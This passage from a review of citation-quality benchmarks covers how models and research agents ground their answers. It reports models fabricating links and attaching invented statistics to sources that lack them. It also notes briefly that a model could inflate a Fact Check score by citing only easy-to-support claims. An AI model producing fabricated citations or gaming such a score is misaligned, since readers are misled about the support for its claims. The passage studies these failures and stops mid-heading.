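Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, found the same pattern in arguments written by people. They used P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems in which human annotators wrote out each step of the solution and listed the premises or earlier steps it depends on. One problem has two premises:

1. Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician.
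2. He was a member of both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag.

The annotator concluded that some German politician belonged to both bodies and cited only premise 2. That premise doesn't establish that Schmidt was German or a politician, so the conclusion needs both premises.

To check such steps automatically, Ansari and Liza used a language model, o3-mini, to translate each step into formal logic. A program called Z3 then tested whether the cited premises could all be true while the conclusion was false. If that was impossible, the conclusion followed from the premises. Z3 applies logical rules, whereas an entailment model makes a prediction from the wording, but Z3's result can still be wrong if the translation is wrong.

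Of 1,305 steps that Z3 checked, 230 (17.6%) did not follow from what the annotator had cited. Ansari and Liza retested those 230 with all of the problem's original premises, and 191 followed. In most of these 230 steps, the annotator had drawn a valid conclusion but recorded the wrong support for it, often by leaving out a premise, as in the Schmidt example.

The other 39 steps didn't follow even from the full set. A manual review attributed 21 to errors in human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to the dataset's own formal version of the premises. In one of the reasoning errors, the premise was that three things were not all true of a song, and the annotator concluded that a particular one of them was false. No extra citation could support that step, so it is the human equivalent of a response failure.

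The 17.6% doesn't measure how often people cite badly in general, because Ansari and Liza kept only 386 of 871 written solutions. They excluded the rest mostly because the dataset's formal premises often failed to support its own answer. They checked o3-mini's translations by hand for the 39 steps and for 50 of the steps that passed (46 of the 50 were faithful), but not for the 191.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about gold labels, which usually come from annotators doing much the same job. If a benchmark used the Schmidt step as its gold evidence, a model that cited only premise 2 would get perfect precision and recall, while a model that cited both premises, and so proved the conclusion, would get only 50% precision.

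## Long documents: pointing to the right place

Most documents in CiteControl are short, so a reader given only a document number can find the evidence quickly. If the document is a 40-page report, the reader still has a lot to search through. Some benchmarks for long documents avoid this problem by not asking for citations, while others require the model to cite the exact location.

### FACTS Grounding: support without citations

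*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. Its benchmark, FACTS Grounding, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, or tens of pages. One request is for a summary of the complications in a study of pregnancy after 40. The benchmark excludes requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so it mostly tests whether a model sticks to the text.

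The scoring has three steps:

1. An LLM judge reads the prompt and the answer, and decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
2. A judge decides whether the answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is.
3. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass, and the final score is the average over the judges.

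Without the second step, a model could score well by being vague. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports that reply, but the reply doesn't identify the challenges. In the first version, an answer failed this check only if all three judges rejected it, and the check lowered final scores by 1% to 5%.

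The highest score in January 2025 was 83.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but changed the judges, and in December 2025 the highest score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, nearly tied. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemini 3 Pro as the leader of the FACTS suite, whose score averages four benchmarks, but on this benchmark it scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

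Stricter judges probably explain much of the drop since January. Cheng and colleagues compared judges on 320 answers that people had already labelled. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19 | 54 |
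| GPT-4o (first version) | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 46 | 69 |

The old judges missed most of the ungrounded answers. The new ones catch more, but GPT-5, acting as a judge, failed 36% of the answers while people failed 21%, so a score of 70% may be too harsh on the model. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, and even within one version, a difference of a few points between models reflects the judges as much as the models.

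FACTS Grounding also cannot detect citation failures. An answer with perfect citations and an answer with none get the same score, because the judge searches the document itself rather than relying on the citations. In the first version, the prompt that worked best for the Gemini and GPT-4o judges required an excerpt that *fully* entails each supported sentence, with several excerpts joined if necessary. Readers need these excerpts to check an answer but don't receive them, so a reader who doubts one sentence of a passing answer still has to search the document.

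### CiteVQA: marking the evidence on the page

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. Nearly half of the questions come with more than one document. The model must answer each question and locate each piece of evidence by giving a page number and the four coordinates of a box around it. Each box should enclose one complete element, such as a paragraph, table or figure.

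Language models produced the questions and the gold labels. Agents collected related elements from the documents into an "evidence package", and a model wrote a question and answer from it. Another model then had to answer the question from the package alone. Ma and colleagues hid the elements one at a time and labelled an element *crucial* if a strong model could no longer answer correctly without it. They discarded questions with no crucial element. The average package has 2.57 elements, and the published totals imply that about 1.6 of them are crucial.

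Hiding one element at a time misses evidence that the package contains twice. If the package for the coup claim held documents 2, 4 and 5, only document 4 would be crucial, because 2 and 5 both identify the capital. But document 4 alone isn't sufficient. This method can also miss an element because the model already knows the fact. Ma and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with no documents, but the remaining questions can still include individual steps that it knows. Finding every crucial element therefore doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence.

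To decide whether a model has found an element, the scorer divides the area where the model's box and the reference box overlap by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU), and 0.5 is enough for a match. Suppose the model's box covers exactly the top half of a crucial paragraph. The overlap is half a paragraph and the total area is one paragraph, so the IoU is 0.5 and the box counts, even if the evidence is in the bottom half. A box of the right size that sits half a paragraph too low has an IoU of 0.33 and doesn't count.

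Three numbers go into the main score:

- *Recall* is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match.
- *Relevance* is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well the contents of the boxes support the answer.
- *Answer correctness* is a judge's rating of the answer against the reference answer, also from 0 to 5.

An answer earns a point for Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) if its correctness is at least 4 and either its relevance is at least 4 or its recall is at least 0.6. High relevance can make up for low recall because a model may cite good evidence that isn't among the crucial elements.

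### Whether one region is enough

The SAA rule requires neither one crucial region nor all of them. Through recall, the number depends on how many there are:

| Crucial regions | Matches needed for recall of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 |

If there are three crucial regions, a model can miss one and still pass. But by the benchmark's own test, a strong model needs the missing region, so the cited evidence is probably insufficient.

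An answer can pass on relevance without any minimum recall. One question asks how much the energy gap of a niobium compound widens between two states, which requires subtracting 0.14 from 0.40. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly with a recall of only 0.5, but passed because the judge rated the relevance 4. That seems fair here, since Ma and colleagues say that it cited the corresponding evidence, and one of its boxes may have been a poor fit. Still, the rating is a loose test of sufficiency. A 4 means that the boxes contain the "core evidence with minor flaws", and the judge is instructed to rate off-centre boxes and missing evidence on the same scale.

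SAA also doesn't directly penalise surplus boxes on the recall route. A model that boxed every paragraph on the right page would get full recall, though the reader would gain little. Ma and colleagues separately report precision of 59.9% for their best model and 25.9% for GPT-5.4.

SAA is still much stricter than scoring the answer alone. The table multiplies the average answer rating by 20 to put it on a 100-point scale:

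| Model (tested in 2026) | Answer correctness | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers of the 20 models but came third on SAA. Qwen3.6-Plus's answers were about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its SAA was less than a quarter of Gemini's. Answer correctness is an average rating and SAA is a pass rate, so the gap between the two scores isn't the exact share of right answers with bad evidence. At least for the weaker models, the gap is too large for this difference in scoring to matter much.

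A bad citation here can look convincing. One question is about the hourly rates a contractor would charge for two jobs in each of five optional contract years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but put its box around a different pricing table, where the first-year rate for one of the jobs is $145 instead of $170. A reader who followed the citation would conclude that the answer was wrong.

Some of the difference between models comes from the input they received. The Gemini models received the original PDF files, the GPT models received full-resolution images of the pages, and most of the open models received smaller images because of their shorter context windows. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. The lower resolution hurt the model's ability to draw a box in the right place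 much more than its ability to read the page.

### Where the failures come from

Ma and colleagues sorted the answers that failed SAA into four groups:

- Wrong answer: the correctness rating is below 4.
- Wrong page: the answer is right, but the evidence is on the wrong page or there is no box.
- Wrong element: the page is right, but no box has much overlap with a crucial element.
- Imprecise box: a box overlaps a crucial element but doesn't fit it well.

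Imprecise boxes account for only 1.0% to 5.0% of failures, depending on the model, so they aren't the main reason for the low scores. Wrong pages and wrong elements together account for 34.8% to 51.7%. Wrong answers must make up the rest, somewhere between 43% and 64%.

There is no group for incomplete evidence. The sorting uses only the best match between any of the model's boxes and any crucial element. If a model boxes one of two crucial elements perfectly and omits the other, its failure is labelled "imprecise box", even though the actual error is the missing box. That group is small, so it can't contain many such cases. Others may be under "wrong page", because the definition doesn't specify how to classify failures where the model finds only one of two necessary pages.

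CiteControl found that under-citation was the main fault in chained reasoning, so it is a little surprising that CiteVQA shows so little of it. One likely reason is that many CiteVQA questions have only one crucial element, so an answer that cites it has left nothing out. SAA also passes some incomplete sets, which the breakdown therefore excludes.

### How much text to cite

In CiteVQA, models must cite whole paragraphs and tables, whereas in other benchmarks, such as the one for hospital notes, they must cite single sentences. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this choice affects citation quality, using 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B.

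The researchers divided the text into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences, and the model cited blocks by number. The model received the whole document in every condition, and only the numbering changed. The scoring followed LongBench-Cite. Recall measured how well all the blocks cited for a statement together supported it, with half credit for partial support, and precision was the share of cited blocks with relevant information.

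Larger blocks would have an unfair advantage if they simply let the model cite more text. Wang and colleagues therefore compared statements that cited similar numbers of sentences in total. Here are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Sentences cited per statement | F1 with the smallest blocks | F1 with the best block size |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1 sentence) | 0.687 (4 sentences) |
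| 8–15 | 0.372 (1 sentence) | 0.667 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2 sentences) | 0.677 (4 sentences) |

Across the four models, the best block size raised citation F1 by 2% to 97% compared with the smallest, with a median of 40%. The best size was usually four to eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. Answer correctness changed little, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

Citing single sentences can leave out necessary evidence, as an example about a man named Alberic III shows. The model answered correctly, but the evidence was spread over three sentences. One contained his name, and the relationship that the answer depended on came after it. The model cited only the sentence with his name, which did not support the answer by itself. When the same three sentences formed one block, the model cited the block, and the evidence was complete.

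The model could have given sufficient evidence here by citing all three sentences, but citing them individually let it leave some out. Citing a whole paragraph includes the neighbouring sentences the reader needs, even if the model would not have cited them separately. This only helps when the missing evidence is nearby. If the second fact is 20 pages away, a model has to cite two places, however large the blocks are.

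The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In the first three rows of the table, the best result comes from statements that cite exactly one block. These are probably easier than the statements for which the model collected several separate sentences, so the two groups aren't quite comparable. Large blocks also have an advantage in precision, because a block of eight sentences counts as relevant if any part of it is, while eight separate citations must each be relevant. The last row is better evidence because both conditions cite about 19 sentences, in several blocks, and the larger blocks still score much higher. However, the confidence intervals overlap in all four rows, and choosing the best block size after seeing the scores inflates the gains somewhat.

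Block size can also change which model scores highest. Among statements that cite 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence blocks, ahead of Llama 70B (0.398) and GPT-OSS 120B (0.393). With four-sentence blocks, both larger models scored higher than Llama 8B.

Readers have good reason to prefer short citations. They can check one cited sentence in seconds, but with eight they have to work out which ones matter. The F1 score doesn't account for this extra effort. Chen, Li and colleagues' sub-sentence citations aim to be both short and sufficient, but they require the model to assemble even more pieces. A sensible compromise would be to cite the paragraph and highlight its key sentence, so that readers can still see the rest of the evidence if the highlight leaves something out.

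### Judging support and redundancy together

Overlap scores and block sizes only indirectly measure whether the reader gets enough evidence without too much of it. *AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks a judge whether there is enough evidence and whether there is too much. AttriSwarm is a system for questions whose evidence is spread over several pages. A "leader" model breaks the question into searches. Separate copies of a second model then each examine one page and box any evidence they find, and the leader writes the answer from what they return.

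Examining pages separately is meant to stop irrelevant pages from interfering. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant pages to 245 CiteVQA questions while keeping all the evidence. Increasing the number of irrelevant pages from 2 to 32 lowered accuracy by an average of 14.56 points for models that read all the pages at once, but by 1.86 points for AttriSwarm.

For the test of support, an LLM judge sees only the question, the answer and the contents of the cited boxes, grouped by page. It works in this order:

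1. It splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the boxes, without outside knowledge. Arithmetic is allowed.
2. It rates support as full, partial or none, or as unjudgeable if the images are unreadable.
3. It picks a minimal evidence set from the cited pages for whatever claims they support. It labels these pages necessary and the others duplicate, irrelevant or uncertain.
4. It rates how much unnecessary material the boxes themselves contain. Table headers and units don't count as unnecessary, because a reader needs them to interpret the numbers.

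If each document in the coup example were one page, a judge that made no mistakes would give these results:

| Pages cited | Support | Unnecessary pages | Full support without redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | full | none | yes |
| 4 | partial | none | no |
| 2, 3, 4 | full | 3 (irrelevant) | no |
| 2, 4, 5 | full | 2 or 5 (duplicate) | no |
| 4, 5 | full | none | yes |

A citation of pages 4 and 5 passes here, even if the gold labels list only pages 2 and 4. The judge's labels also distinguish too little evidence from too much, which a single relevance rating can't do, so a developer can see whether to add or remove a citation.

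By this measure, AttriSwarm raised the share of answers with full support and no redundancy by 18.1 to 27.5 percentage points over models that read all the pages in one pass. AttriSwarm was trained for this task and the one-pass models weren't, so the division of labour doesn't account for the whole gain. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison between this judge and human readers. The judge has to find every claim, combine evidence from several images and identify pages that add nothing, which is harder than deciding whether one passage supports one sentence.

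## Web research agents: missing, fabricated and unsupported citations

CiteControl and CiteVQA give the model its documents, so a program can easily tell whether a citation points to one of them. A web research agent has to find its own sources. It takes a question, runs anything from a few searches to hundreds, and writes a report with links as citations.

A citation on the open web has to pass five checks. The table applies them to the claim that the coup attempt in the capital of the DR Congo took place on 28 March 2004:

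| What the answer cites | Is there a citation? | Does the source exist? | Does the link open? | Is the page on topic? | Does it support the whole claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | – | – | – | – |
| An invented news article | yes | no | – | – | – |
| A real report, since deleted | yes | yes | no | – | – |
| A page about Congolese music | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| A report that dates a coup attempt in Kinshasa | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
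| That report and a page that calls Kinshasa the capital | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Kinshasa report on its own passes the first four checks and fails only the last. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation. Citation scores rarely measure this adequacy, which depends on things like a study's design and population.

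### Missing citations and dead links

A program can detect a missing citation by looking for a link. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* analyses about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models of the GPT-4o generation. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about 10 relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. Omitting a page isn't always a mistake, because the page may have contributed nothing to the answer. Counting links also can't show which sentences needed a citation.

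To test whether sources exist, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested about 23,000 links that ten systems had cited. If a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none:

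| System (models from 2025) | Links | Failed | Never archived | Archived but now offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The failures in the last two columns need different fixes. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, which suggests it made up the failed addresses instead of retrieving them. About two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's failed links had once worked, so a fresher search index would help more.

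Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count a link as a failure when the page blocked automated visitors. But gaps in the archive raise the rates, because a real page that the archive never copied counts as invented once it goes offline. The check therefore gives good evidence that a link is dead but weaker evidence that the page never existed.

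Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs these checks and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown of the final answers still classes 0.4% to 1.8% of links as "likely hallucinated". A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool also doesn't read the page, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with any live one.

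### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured what happens after the link opens. They gave 14 models a web search tool and asked for reports with citations in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links follow a fixed pattern. Software then processed each report as follows:

1. A parser turns the report into a tree of headings, paragraphs and links. It recognises several citation styles, and needs no language model to do so.
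2. It splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to any uncited sentences before it.
3. A program fetches each cited page.
4. Each pair of a sentence and a page gets three scores of 0 or 1.

*Link Works* is 1 if the page returns readable content. *Relevant Content* is 1 if an LLM judge, reading up to 5,000 characters of the page, decides that it is on the same topic as the sentence. *Fact Check* is 1 if a judge finds that the page supports or is consistent with the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, and 0 if the page contradicts or omits them or the judge is uncertain.

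| Model (tested by May 2026) | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77%. In the clearest case, GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 links failed and 93.7% of citations led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% passed Fact Check. At least 46% of its citations therefore led to a relevant page that did not support the sentence citing it.

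Onweller and colleagues call the last score "factual accuracy", which is a little misleading because the score, like the "according to" test, measures whether the cited source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

The judge also checks each page separately, so when a claim needs two pages to support it, both citations should fail. The rule about uncited sentences can lower the score too. If a paragraph has three sentences from the model's memory and a fourth with a link, the parser attaches the link to all four, so the three missing citations are counted as unsupported ones. But accepting facts that are merely "consistent" with the page could let some unsupported claims through.

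The judge's error rate is unknown. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often they agreed with it. They mention the 5,000-character limit only for the relevance check. If Fact Check used the same shortened text, it would have counted evidence further down a page as absent.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes, because all the published success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, produced a report with valid citations for 83.3% of questions, which is 25 out of 30 but isn't a whole number out of 130. These problems are unlikely to account for a 46-point gap, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret.

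None of the three scores penalises a model for citing too little. Claude Opus 4.5 got the highest Fact Check score, and Onweller and colleagues suggest that citing selectively may be a better strategy than citing exhaustively. But a model could also raise its Fact Check score by citing sources only for the claims that are easiest to support.

### From supported statements to supported answers

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford developed to test medical answers automatically, shows how much the unit of scoring matters. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes the first version, which generated 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered them and cited sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and checked them against the sources.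 Its decisions agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

SourceCheckup reports three numbers:

- Source validity is the share of links that open.
- Statement-level support is the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer supports.
- Response-level support is the share of answers in which every statement has support.

GPT-4 with web search supported 70% of its statements, but fully supported only slightly more than half of its answers. Gemini Pro fully supported as few as 10%. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the expanded 2025 study of seven models found that 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support, and that about 30% of statements were unsupported even for GPT-4o with web search.

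The response-level score is lower because one bad statement fails the whole answer. If each statement has probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with *n* statements is fully supported with probability *pⁿ*:

| Statements supported | Fully supported answers, 5 statements each | 10 statements | 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
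| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a system supports 95% of its statements and its errors are independent, about four in ten of its ten-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement. Longer answers are more likely to contain one, so response-level scores are only fairly comparable when answers are of similar length.

The 70% row predicts far fewer fully supported answers than GPT-4 actually produced, so the unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of the answers. If all the answers were equally long, about 60% of the statements in the half that weren't fully supported would lack support, compared with 30% overall. Question type probably explains some of this concentration, since only 30% of the answers to questions based on Reddit were fully supported.

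SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, so it can't detect a citation attached to the wrong statement. It can detect a source that covers a related topic but doesn't support the statement. For example, one model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but its source discussed only biphasic devices, which send it in both directions.

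*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, for medical questions. Among statements with a direct citation and readable sources, an automatic judge found support for 47.1%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. These figures can't show whether citations have improved or worsened since 2024, because the test used a different judge and looked at each statement's own citations.

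### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

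As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude lost 22. The "approximately 42%" in the paper's abstract is the average of these losses, so it means 42 percentage points. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that tracking which fact came from which source becomes harder as sources are added. That is plausible, and the *AttriSwarm* experiment found that irrelevant pages alone can lower the accuracy of answers. But if overload grew steadily with the number of sources, GPT-5.4's score should fall steadily too, and it fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 by 150.

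Another possible explanation is the scoring method. A report based on two searches can do little more than repeat one or two pages, while a report based on 100 can combine information from several. Since the judge reads one page at a time, it would mark down combined claims even if the cited pages supported them together. Longer reports may also put more uncited sentences before each link. Both effects would lower Fact Check scores without any increase in confusion.

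Chance could also have affected these figures. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage covers, and the figures for two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude. The samples may have been several times larger, but without the counts, both starting points are uncertain.

The experiment is good evidence that more searching doesn't fix citations, but only weak evidence about why. A better test would keep the claims and their evidence the same, add irrelevant pages, and judge all the citations for a claim together.

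### Tracing errors to the stage where they enter

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They check each agent's sentences against the text that agent received rather than against the original web pages.

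Sentences that need no citation drop out first. An LLM judge then applies the following tests in order, stopping at the first failure:

1. Do the agent's inputs fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Do the inputs that carry citations support it by themselves? If not, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is *uncited output*.
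4. Do the inputs covered by the sentence's own citations support it? If not, the error is *insufficient citations*.

Suppose the researcher notes that Kinshasa is the capital, citing document 2, and that a coup attempt took place there on 28 March 2004, citing document 4. If the orchestrator writes the coup claim with no citation, the error is uncited output. If it cites only document 4, the citations are insufficient. If the researcher had left the note about the capital uncited, the error would be uncited input reliance. If the notes contained no date, the error would be a hallucination.

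A sentence without a citation can therefore get any of the first three labels, depending on where its content came from. These labels are more useful to a developer than a count of sentences without citations, because adding a link fixes only uncited output, not problems such as an invented date.

The last test can be too strict when a note cites more than one document. If the note about the capital cites documents 2 and 5, the method drops it unless the new sentence cites both. A sentence that cites documents 2 and 4 would then fail, although its evidence is sufficient.

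Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. For Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had full support. The figure was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method's labels matched theirs 76% of the time.

For AI-Q, the stage that made the most mistakes was not the one that got most of the blame:

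| AI-Q agent | Share of its sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is the tracing procedure, which starts with the report, works backwards and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the procedure counts the error only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and earlier stages may have contributed to some of them.

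About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. These citations would pass a link check and most relevance checks.

The agent-level results are also relevant to the overload explanation. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarised one page at a time, made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the pages from a search together. The systems use different models, which could explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that many of the mistakes arise when a searcher combines pages.

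Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator the copied snippets instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the recall gains are uncertain.

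*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also reports that errors spread from one step to later ones. It used the 100 questions on which Gemini Deep Research hallucinated most, so its results are useful for studying why agents fail but not for estimating how often.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Some researchers who use language models to write papers have published invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models became common.

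By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The annual total assumes that the trend continued to December. Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, so rejecting only papers full of fakes would miss most of the problem.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

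Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, about twice what the *Lancet* audit found there over more than three years. The audit excluded 28.5 million of 125.6 million references because they had no DOI or PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. Zhao's estimate is a statistical excess, so it could include real sources that databases have become worse at covering. Both studies show a steep rise, but the *Lancet* figure is better treated as a minimum and Zhao's as a rough estimate of the total.

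Peer review doesn't catch most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the suspected fakes were still there. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. He began the project after an AI tool inserted a fake reference into his own commentary while polishing it. He missed it when he checked the references, but an editor noticed.

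Published research on AI and computing education also cites work that does not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In 2026, the ACL conference found such references in more than 100 accepted papers. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 confirmed cases across 14 papers. Cases at one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

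Checking whether a reference exists sounds like an ideal job for software, but current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, of which 33 had problems, including wrong authors and broken DOIs as well as invented papers:

| Tool (2026) | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
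| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Causes of false alarms include misread PDFs and gaps in the databases. False alarms matter more outside the test, where invented references are rare. At arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references would contain 39 invented ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 5,050 other references, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would point to an invented reference. The test covered only three documents, and the tool would probably do better on cleaner files, but a person still has to look up whatever these tools flag. A confirmed match shows that the paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

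### Real cases, wrong pages

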